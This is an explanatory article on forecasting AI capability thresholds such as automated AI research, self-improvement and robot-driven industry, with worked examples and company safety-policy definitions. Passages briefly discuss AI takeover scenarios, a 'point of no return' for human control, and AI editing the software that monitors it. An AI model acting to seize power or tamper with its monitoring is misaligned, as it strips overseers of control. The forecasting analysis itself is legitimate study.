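# Capability thresholds short of general superiority: automated AI research, self-improvement, and robot-driven science and industry

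## Why forecasters look for thresholds short of doing everything better than people

People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) usually estimate when it will reach a particular milestone. The most familiar milestone is general superiority, the point at which machines do every task better than people. Some forecasters think this is the wrong milestone. They argue that a few abilities would help AI gain the rest faster, so most of the change AI brings could happen while it still does many things badly. These abilities are doing the research that improves AI, making scientific discoveries more broadly, and running factories that can build more machines, including the machines that AI runs on.

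If they are right, a government that plans around the arrival of general superiority may be years too late for the decisions that matter. But the argument has several parts, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the rest. Someone can agree that better AI helps to build better AI and still doubt that the effect is large enough to be decisive.

### The trouble with "every task"

The best-known forecasts of general superiority come from a survey of AI academics in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. In one version of the question, 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the other, 774 respondents estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation.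 Both versions concerned what would be feasible, regardless of what employers adopted.

Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Other writers usually call these years the survey's medians, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does.

The two dates are about seventy years apart, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the dates ought to be close. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps thinking through particular jobs, which only the occupation group did, made people more cautious, or perhaps "occupation" made them think of physical work and "task" did not. The form of the answer also mattered. Respondents who named the year at which the chance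 would reach 50% put the every-task milestone 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. People seem unable to picture the every-task milestone clearly enough to date it.

Even if everyone agreed on what general superiority meant, AI would not reach it until it could do the slowest task on the list. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need another 17 years before it could install the electrical wiring in a new house. If machines did all the science, engineering and management while people still did the wiring, AI would fall short of general superiority, but people would probably think the big change had already happened.

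Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for related reasons. In early 2026 she disagreed with the writer Dean Ball over whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI, but she did not find the dispute very interesting. She prefers to choose a milestone that fits the question being asked. She wants to know whether AI systems could take over the world, so she watches for a population of AIs and machines that could keep itself going if every human died. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long that will take.

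### From Good's machine to Karnofsky's PASTA

The idea that AI might take over its own improvement is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces one line of this thinking to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. Later writers mostly build on the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 article the philosopher David Chalmers quotes at the start of *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". He argued that the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make", because designing machines is one of those activities. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

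Forecasters who look for lower thresholds build on Good's argument, even though it starts from a machine that is generally superior to people. The argument depends on only one of the machine's abilities, designing machines, and would still hold if the machine had no talent for poetry or diplomacy.

Chalmers gives a general version of the argument. Let G be an ability that amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to create systems with G. Let H be another ability that people care about, and suppose that a large enough gain in G always produces some small gain in H. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then both G and H will explode unless something interrupts the process. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific kind of reasoning. The first system need not be any good at H. Chalmers adds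 that the process could in principle begin with a system well below human level overall, though he doubts that such systems are easy to find.

Both suppositions can fail. The gains in G may shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers imagines a 10% improvement that leads to one of 5%, then one of 2.5%, and so on. G keeps improving but levels off about 21% above its starting point, so there is no explosion. G may also grow rapidly without increasing H. Chalmers finds it more plausible that a self-amplifying ability would increase the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy, and one could also ask whether it would increase the capacity to repair a lathe.

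Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) proposed a milestone that does not require AI to outperform people at everything. The milestone, called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), is AI that can take over more or less "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". It could be a single system or many specialised ones that write papers, design experiments or manufacturing processes, and manage or judge the work. Karnofsky wanted to avoid the associations that the term AGI had acquired, and he thought "something narrower" would be more than enough to make this the most important century in history.

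His mechanism differs a little from Good's because it relies on the number of AI systems as much as on their intelligence. Some new ideas lead to more and better AI systems, which then produce further ideas. In 2021 this loop was incomplete because computers helped with innovation but people still had to do part of the work, and the supply of people grows slowly. AI that was only as good as people at making more such AI would complete the loop, even if it was no smarter than Einstein, because people can copy software far faster than they can raise and educate scientists.

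PASTA is still a broad threshold. "All of the human activities" behind technological progress presumably include much manual work in laboratories and workshops. The definition also does not specify how large the speed-up would be, and automating a process does not by itself make it ten times faster. Later writers have therefore tended to split PASTA up and treat AI research as a separate threshold.

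AI academics have been unsure about this argument. Grace and colleagues asked about 300 of their respondents about a version of the loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years as a result. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The median estimate was only 20% for an explosive speed-up within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. The medians barely moved between 2016 and 2023. But all these questions assumed general superiority, so the answers are weak evidence of what the same people would expect from AI that could do research and not much else.

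### What makes a narrower threshold matter more

A narrower threshold can matter more than general superiority only if it comes earlier, causes much of what follows, and has effects that are hard to undo. If the effects were easy to undo, people could wait to see what happened and then reverse it.

Learning to read is an everyday example of such a threshold. A seven-year-old who can read is still worse than an adult at almost everything, but the skill lasts and speeds up learning in subjects as different as history, chemistry and cookery. A parent who wants to know how a child's schooling is going will learn more from when the child starts to read than from when the child surpasses the parent at everything, which may never happen. The comparison understates the importance of automated AI research, which could help build more capable AI, whereas reading doesn't enable a child to build a faster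 brain.

Many milestones do not meet all of these conditions. Chess, for example, met the first and third but not the second. Computers permanently surpassed people at chess long ago, but that did not help anyone automate nursing or mining.

The third condition gets less attention than the other two, but it is central to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that forecasters should care about the "point of no return", "the day we lose most of our ability to ...", and that this day could easily come before AI has visibly raised economic growth. Automating the world economy takes new products, new factories and cheap AI, while one very capable system might be enough to win a political struggle, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

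Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to change that. World output was then still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo rightly warns against relying heavily on the analogy, since one case can't show how often power shifts before output does. But it does show that this can happen, so economic growth is not a safe warning sign of a shift in power.

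On its face, automated AI research does not meet the third condition, irreversibility, because a company can switch the systems off again. The case for irreversibility therefore depends on what would stop companies from doing so. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even where the developers dislike the consequences. They also describe a scenario in which research accelerates in secret inside a company and outsiders notice only once the resulting systems are at work in the world. These claims are about companies and governments more than about machines, and a change in policy could make them false.

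### Research, production and compute

AI research, which many authors call AI R&D, is all the work of making AI systems better. Toner and colleagues divide it roughly between scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results, and engineers, who write the code, keep the experiments running, fix bugs and assemble data. AI production is everything needed to make and run the hardware: mines, chip plants and their equipment, power stations and data centres. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better chips as part of AI R&D. Cotra keeps production separate, which is useful because a laboratory can change its software in an afternoon, while a chip plant takes far longer to build.

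AI developers need compute, or computing power, both to train systems and to run them. They can get a stronger system by using more compute in training or by finding software that gets more out of the same compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so it accounts for both kinds of improvement. A company that triples its training compute and doubles its software's efficiency multiplies its effective compute by six.

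A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some threshold. Takeoff is the period from one threshold to much stronger ones. Authors disagree about where it begins and ends, so a forecast of "a five-year takeoff" means little unless it specifies both. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy concentrates on an earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact to human-level AI. He starts from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. According to the summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his best guess was that AI able to do all such tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute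 as AI at that starting point, which could come from a hundredfold increase in training compute and a hundredfold gain in software efficiency.

### The order many authors expect

Many of these authors expect AI to automate AI research first, then other cognitive work, and physical industry last. Within AI research, the AI Futures Project expects AI to automate coding before the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

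The case for this order is partly economic. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* notes that the first AI systems able to replace a remote worker may be expensive to run and scarce, in which case they will go first to fields with very high salaries, such as AI research. Raw reasoning ability also seems to matter more in research than in most jobs. Toner and colleagues observe that AI companies know their own models' strengths and weaknesses, and know best how to test and train for the tasks their own staff do all day.

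In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, however, respondents asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. They also expected it to take 19 years before AI could carry out a machine-learning study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference, two years longer than they expected for wiring a house. Their views deserve attention because they do this work, but people see the difficulties of their own trade more clearly than those of other trades. By July 2025, participants at Toner's workshop were describing routine use of AI for coding inside the leading companies. Helping with the job is far from taking it over, but this use does suggest that computing was a poor choice for one of the last occupations to be automated.

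*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe as rough, gives several reasons why physical industry comes last. Physical tasks are more varied than those in AI research, records of how people do them are scarce and costly to collect, and physical constraints slow progress. Feedback is also slower, because a company can run millions of copies of a capable AI system as soon as it is trained, but would need years to build its first million humanoid robots even with a perfect design. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects the first stage to lead to the last, with automated research yielding AI that learns new skills, including operating robots and making semiconductors, from far less data. Other forecasters expect the automation of ordinary work to matter more than the automation of AI research.

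Robot-driven industry could also speed up AI research. Forethought expects the supply of compute and energy to grow much faster once robots can build chip plants and power stations, and AI research would be among the first uses.

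## How the thresholds are defined

Anyone who forecasts that AI will automate its own research before it automates physical industry needs a test for when each has happened. Ajeya Cotra's test is to imagine removing all the people from a sector, leaving the machines, and to estimate how far output would fall.

Cotra's milestones in Planned Obsolescence mark how far a sector has moved from complete dependence on human labor. In every major sector so far, output would have fallen by 100% if people had stopped working. Farms have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would sit idle and people would starve just as they would have then.

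### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A sector reaches adequacy when its machines could, for the first time, produce something without people, though they might do very badly.

It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people. At that point, people would probably still be better at many important subtasks, so giving those subtasks to AIs would reduce output a good deal.

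AI reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. In Cotra's example, someone who wanted to win as many chess games as possible per dollar would use computers alone, because a person teamed with a computer can draw against another computer only by deferring to their teammate on every move. Measuring per dollar matters because a company could ignore useless staff, so removing them raises output only if they use up resources, such as money for wages or the time that AIs spend dealing with them.

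Cotra applies these levels to AI research and to AI production, because she expects those two sectors to set the pace for all the others. This gives six milestones:

- **AI research adequacy:** AI agents with no human researchers or engineers could still advance the field, however slowly.
- **AI research parity:** AI developers would lose more progress by switching off their research agents than by sending their researchers home. Cotra thinks the field would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with thousands today.
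- **AI research supremacy:** human researchers would only get in the way.
- **AI production adequacy:** the mines, chip plants and power stations could turn out some AI hardware with nobody working in them.
- **AI production parity:** that supply chain would suffer more from losing its AIs and robots than from losing its workers.
- **AI production supremacy:** the supply chain would produce more without people.

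Cotra argues that AI production supremacy would bring supremacy at practically any physical goal that an outsider could check, such as launching something into space or mining ore. She reasons that making AI hardware takes a wide range of physical and scientific skills. This assumes that those skills carry over to other work, which seems more likely for building rockets than for nursing sick animals.

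### A worked example

In the removal test, the losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. If people are responsible for 90% of output, machines can still be responsible for more than 10%. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people, so the two losses add up to more than 190%.

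The total can also be less than 100%. If people and AIs can do the same work, and a shortage of something else holds the work back, then losing either group does little damage.

Suppose a laboratory measures its progress in points per month on a set of benchmarks, and suppose it somehow knows how fast it would go with only its people or only its AIs. These figures are invented:

| Date | People and AIs | People only | AIs only | Loss without people | Loss without AIs | Highest milestone met |
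|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 8 | 1 | 90% | 20% | Adequacy |
| Middle | 25 | 8 | 10 | 60% | 68% | Parity |
| Late | 100 | 8 | 105 | none (5% gain) | 92% | Supremacy |

At the early date, the AIs alone would make one point of progress a month, which is very slow but enough for adequacy. At the middle date, the AIs alone would make more progress than the people alone, so the laboratory has reached parity, though it would still lose more than half of its progress without the people. At the late date, the laboratory would make five more points of progress a month without the people.

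Cotra had earlier used a different threshold, called "full automation" of AI research. The leading AI company would cross it if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She admits that the 25% is fairly arbitrary. In the example, the laboratory's AIs would have to make more than 18.75 points a month on their own to meet this threshold at the middle date. They make only 10, so the laboratory crosses it some time between the middle and late dates.

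Cotra describes full automation as somewhat beyond parity. That will usually be right, but it does not follow from the definitions. A laboratory very short of computers might make 100 points of progress a month with everyone, 85 with only people and 80 with only AIs. It could fire its staff and lose just 20% of its progress, which counts as full automation. But losing the AIs would reduce its progress by only 15%, less than losing the staff would, so it has not reached parity. This case could be realistic if a shortage of computing power proves to be the main limit on AI research.

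None of these levels measures speed. Each milestone depends only on how the rates in its row of the table compare with each other, so it would be the same if they were all ten times higher or lower. The result may also depend on how long one waits after the people leave. Cotra thought that if today's AI agents took over all AI research and engineering, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, which a test lasting a few days could miss.

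### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project uses five milestones, which start with one part of AI research and rise to superhuman ability at almost all mental work. The project defines its milestones more precisely than Cotra defines hers because its model has to estimate a date for each one.

An **automated coder** can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. To qualify, it would have to do the coding for a present-day project on its own, as productively as the project's human coders would without AI, while using 5% of the project's computing power. This threshold is close to Cotra's parity but covers only coding.

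The forecasters had earlier set a much higher bar than the automated coder, which would only have to match a company's existing engineers. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, defined a "superhuman coder" as a system that would let a company run 30 agents for every human research engineer, again on 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would get 3,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer.

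A **superhuman AI researcher** can do all of AI research. It must qualify as an automated coder and have research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its taste must be as good as that of a present-day project whose researchers are all as skilled as its best one. The AIs may use only 1% of the project's computing power to meet this standard, because people currently put less labour into choosing experiments than into coding.

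A **superintelligent AI researcher** is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the median one, by a factor of two. The AI Futures Project measures these gaps in standard deviations (*s*), which express how unusual a level of skill is within a group:

*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × [*s*(best) − *s*(median)]

If the best researcher at a company is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 6 above the best, or 9 above the median. To interpret this number, the forecasters imagine drawing an endless supply of researchers, as if from parallel Earths, and seeing how rare the AI's level of skill would be. On a normal bell curve, fewer than one researcher in a billion billion would be at least 9 standard deviations above the median. The forecasters can use this definition in their model's calculations, but an observer would have very little to look for when judging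 whether an AI meets it.

**Top-expert-dominating AI** can match or beat leading human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all of them at once, since there may not be enough computers to run that many copies, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

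**Superintelligence** could do the same jobs much better. Its lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. The forecasters imagine a median professional drawn from everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, as if all of them had trained for the job. This keeps the threshold from depending on how many people enter each profession and how good they are.

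The AI Futures Project warns that its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the tests for the last two milestones are less exact than they look.

The two schemes differ most on physical work. The AI Futures Project's ladder covers only cognitive tasks, so AI could reach the top while people still ran every chip plant. Such a world would not meet Cotra's threshold for supremacy in AI production, and might not meet even her threshold for adequacy.

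The thresholds also use different baselines for comparison. The test for an automated coder compares AIs with people working without AI. Cotra's tests for full automation and supremacy compare AIs with people and AIs working together, which is harder to match because AI makes people more productive. The AI Futures Project imagines putting its AIs into a present-day company, whereas Cotra's full-automation test refers to whichever company is in the lead at the time. By 2030 the leading company's code and experiments may be much more complicated, so AI that could have replaced the programmers of 2025 might not be able to replace those of 2030.

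The ladder has no equivalent of adequacy, and an automated coder could arrive before or after AI research adequacy. The coder could come first if AIs wrote flawless code but had no research taste, because they would run pointless experiments and research would stop without people. Adequacy could come first if a huge number of mediocre agents slowly advanced research while still being worse at coding than a company's staff.

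### Thresholds in company safety policies

The leading AI companies have their own definitions, which they use to decide what safeguards their models need.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because AI systems are probably strongest there and partly because it is easier to assess.

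Anthropic's models can meet this threshold by passing either a staff test or a pace test. They pass the staff test if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" for no more than five times what those people cost. The pace test requires a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably linked to the automation of AI research.

For the pace test, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling. Because of the word "expect", the company can decide that it has met the threshold before it measures any doubling.

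Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In the policy, it means "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" without the speed-up. In Anthropic's example, compute and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. It would grow 81-fold in two normal years, or in one year at double the rate of progress.

Automated researchers would mostly improve software, at least at first. If compute still grew only threefold in that year, software efficiency would have to grow 27-fold to make up the rest, which is three normal years of software progress. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall far short of this, and Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its pace.

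Readers had found an earlier wording of the pace test ambiguous. Anthropic changed it in April so that it could not be taken to mean doubling researchers' productivity, according to the company's notes on the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026). A year earlier, the company had split its AI research threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

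Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, still separates replacement from acceleration. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at "approximately comparable" total cost. Google does not specify how much acceleration counts as substantial.

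Google recommends tighter security for a model at the automation level than for one at the acceleration level, because someone with enough computers who stole a model that could replace any research team might soon be able to build far more powerful ones. Google expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took one model would get only part of the benefit.

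OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the risks have been sufficiently reduced, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. One of the categories it tracks is AI self-improvement, where the Critical level includes a test for a "superhuman research-scientist". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from an AI with such narrow abilities. It also calls for outside bodies to decide when a model has crossed the threshold, since OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer.

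OpenAI may soon change these definitions. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still has a section on self-improvement, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

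OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist" threshold tests skill. Anthropic's staff test and Google's automation level concern whether AI can replace workers, and Anthropic's pace test and Google's acceleration level measure the rate of progress.

A company can test a model's skills before releasing it, but the results may mislead. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of GPT-4, which could pass the bar exam but lacked abilities that a practising lawyer needs, such as a reliable memory. Whether AI can replace workers is closer to what people want to know, but a company is unlikely to dismiss its researchers to find out. A company can also measure its rate of progress, but a change in that rate may show up late and have several causes. Google plans to use evidence about its own progress when it assesses both of its levels. It reasons that outsiders might try harder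 than its testers to get dangerous help out of a model, but are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

### Ability, use and effect

Many of these definitions don't clearly distinguish between whether AI could do the work, whether anyone uses it to do the work, and whether the work then goes faster.

Anthropic's staff test measures only ability, so its models could pass while every researcher kept their job. The automated coder is also defined by ability, since the test puts it into a company only hypothetically. A company may have good reasons not to use an ability its models have. For example, it might refuse to let them edit the software that monitors them.

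Cotra's milestones for AI production depend much more on use, because even a very capable AI can't repair a power station that has no robots. In Planned Obsolescence, she makes a similar point about self-sufficient AI, her milestone of AIs and machines that could outlast humanity. AI might be capable of running its whole supply chain while people still built and maintained the power stations. She doesn't mind this dependence on use, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as they can. The gap between ability and use could be even shorter in AI research, which needs no robots.

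Data on AI use can be hard to interpret. Second Thoughts considers measuring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it can resolve. But people would use AI to clear the requests it could handle, leaving only the others open, so its score would stay close to zero however good it became. Job losses are also an unreliable sign of ability, because regulation and other friction often delay them, while some employers bring in AI before it is ready.

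A laboratory can use AI heavily without speeding up its research much. If it spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, for example, AI that writes the code ten times faster will save little time. AI can also have a large effect on the pace of research without being able to do the whole job. In the invented laboratory at the early date, the AIs raise progress from 8 points a month to 10, although they would make almost no progress alone. AIs that still needed people every day might double a laboratory's pace, in which case Anthropic's models would pass the pace test before the staff test.

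Adequacy could pass unnoticed because nobody would have reason to use it. At the early date the laboratory makes 10 points a month, and it would make the same 10 even if the AIs could make none alone. To find out whether they could, it would have to send everyone home and give up at least 90% of its progress. Cotra expects that no company would hand its research to barely adequate AIs.

Even if a company tried it, the answer might take years. Cotra doubts that today's agents are adequate at AI research, but she isn't sure. She can imagine tens of thousands of them writing a lot of terrible code and eventually moving the field forward a little. A company could run a smaller trial by giving some agents their own computers and no human help for a few months. Success would be informative, but failure would not settle much, because a larger group with more time might still make some progress.

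## What limits the speed-up from automating AI research

If a laboratory used AI for all its coding, its research could still go less than twice as fast, because the other steps in research would take as much time and computing power as before.

### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn mathematics better if it saw the easy problems first. An engineer writes code to sort the problems and train a small model on them. The training run uses a few hundred chips for a week. The researcher then works out whether the model really improved or the result was a fluke, and decides what to try next.

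Coming up with an idea, writing the code and interpreting the result all take labour. Running the experiment takes very little labour, but it uses compute, and researchers have to wait for it to finish. AI that writes code faster shortens the coding and perhaps some of the analysis, such as writing scripts to plot the results. It does not supply better ideas or shorten a week-long training run.

A small study that Toner and colleagues cite divides AI research into six activities, of which only running experiments and analysing the results are mainly engineering.

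A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. They can work on another project while they wait. If everyone does that, waiting matters less, and the limit becomes the number of experiments the company has chips to run. Experiments already take up most of the chips companies devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for the final training of its models.

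### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science for how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If that part originally took a share *p* of the total time, and now goes *s* times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose one research cycle takes eight days of labour, four of them coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The coding then takes half a day, so the labour takes four and a half days instead of eight. Here *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 8, so the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8x. Even if the coding took no time, the other four days would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 2x.

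If each cycle also includes eight days of waiting for the experiment, automation shortens it from 16 days to 12.5, and the speed-up falls further, to about 1.3x.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI does it 8 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 90% | 4.7x | 10x |
| 99% | 7.5x | 100x |

Once AI does half of the work eight times as fast, making it even faster at that half achieves little, and much less than teaching it to do more of the other half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of improvement. In its model, as AI technology advances, each unit of compute supplies more research input and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

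Companies can reduce that share by training models for the tasks that hold them back, as Daniel Paleka argues in *Four views of AI automation*. But the list of such tasks may also grow. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research might still go very fast in that case, but people would remain central to it.

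### The bet against the law

In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman estimates that, based on the median forecasts behind the scenario, people would need well over a century to reach superintelligence without AI tools or additional compute. The forecasters shorten this to a few years by assuming that AI will speed up research 5x once it reaches the superhuman coder milestone, 25x at superhuman AI researcher, 250x at superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000x at superintelligence.

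Newman objects that such speed-ups require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the process. By Amdahl's law, if even 0.1% of the original work still goes at its old pace, the speed-up can't exceed 1,000x, so a 2,000x speed-up is impossible. He lists many activities besides running experiments, including cleaning data, designing tests of models and evaluating their safety, and he expects some to be much harder to automate than others.

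*AI 2027* anticipated the objection with the example of an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but worse than people at carrying them out. It argues that even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster, choosing better ones could still more than double the pace of progress.

This reply works because Amdahl's law takes the amount of work as given, and better choices reduce it. Suppose a discovery takes ten of the 16-day cycles described above, or 160 days. Coding eight times as fast would cut this to 125 days. Choosing better experiments, so that only five cycles were needed, would cut it to 80 days without any faster coding, because each cycle avoided saves its waiting time and compute as well as its labour. With both improvements, the discovery would take 62.5 days.

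Newman accepts that good choices of experiments can make up for some slow steps, but doubts they can make up for all of them. He also expects AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learns to choose them well. If he is right about the order, good choices won't make up for the slow steps in the years when AI codes brilliantly but has mediocre judgement.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Newman in the comments that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as the best people at the whole job, so no human-only tasks remain to slow it down. Even where it is no better than a person, it can do the same work much faster. Newman agreed that he had misread the milestones. They still disagree about how long AI will take to reach such a demanding milestone, and how much a merely superhuman coder would speed up research before then. Greenblatt thinks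 compute could still be a very important limit, since an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person has to wait just as long for a training run.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), writing on the website of the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to infer researcher uplift from this figure, meaning the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has risen. He presents his conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

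Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with code. Producing eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

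Amdahl's law gave only 1.8x for what looks like the same situation because it assumed that every cycle needs a fixed amount of code. Under that assumption, a researcher who codes eight times as fast completes 1.8 times as many cycles, and so writes 1.8 times as much code. Code output could never more than double, however fast coding became. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so its staff must be writing far more code for each hour of other work. Kwa assumes that they divide their time to make the most research progress, which implies that the extra code is worth having.

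Kwa also tests how the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs with an elasticity of zero are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while inputs with a high elasticity are nearly interchangeable, like butter and margarine. Economists call inputs complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one. Kwa's simplest model has an elasticity of exactly one.

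| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, people will spend less time coding, so they must have become far faster at it to produce eight times as much, and that frees many hours for other work. If extra code is very useful, they will spend most of their time coding, and a modest speed-up would explain the rise. The estimates agree so closely partly by luck, because the effects cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to eight. Kwa rejects the first row because he doubts that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their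 time coding.

The estimate is more sensitive to how valuable the extra code is. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's range falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, but the comparison included only ten developers, so the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.8 lowers the uplift to about 2x. Some of the code may be barely useful, such as an experiment-monitoring page that nobody would have bothered to build by hand, and people may write more of it because coding with AI is fun.

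Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. That seems a little overconfident, because the problems with AI code can compound. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is worthless, useful code has increased only by a factor of 2.7, and Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of 1.6x. Even so, his analysis makes it hard to believe that the effect is negligible.

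Researcher uplift is not the same as faster AI progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, one reading of a 4x uplift is that Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if its technical staff worked four hours for every hour they work now. The staff would still have to share the same chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Greenblatt to allow for this:

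overall speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If compute stays fixed, making researchers 2.83x as productive makes progress only about 1.8x as fast, and doubling the pace requires making them about 3.5x as productive. This may explain how AI could be "well short" of doubling Anthropic's overall pace, as the company reported in April 2026, even if its researchers were already more than twice as productive.

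### More labour with the same compute

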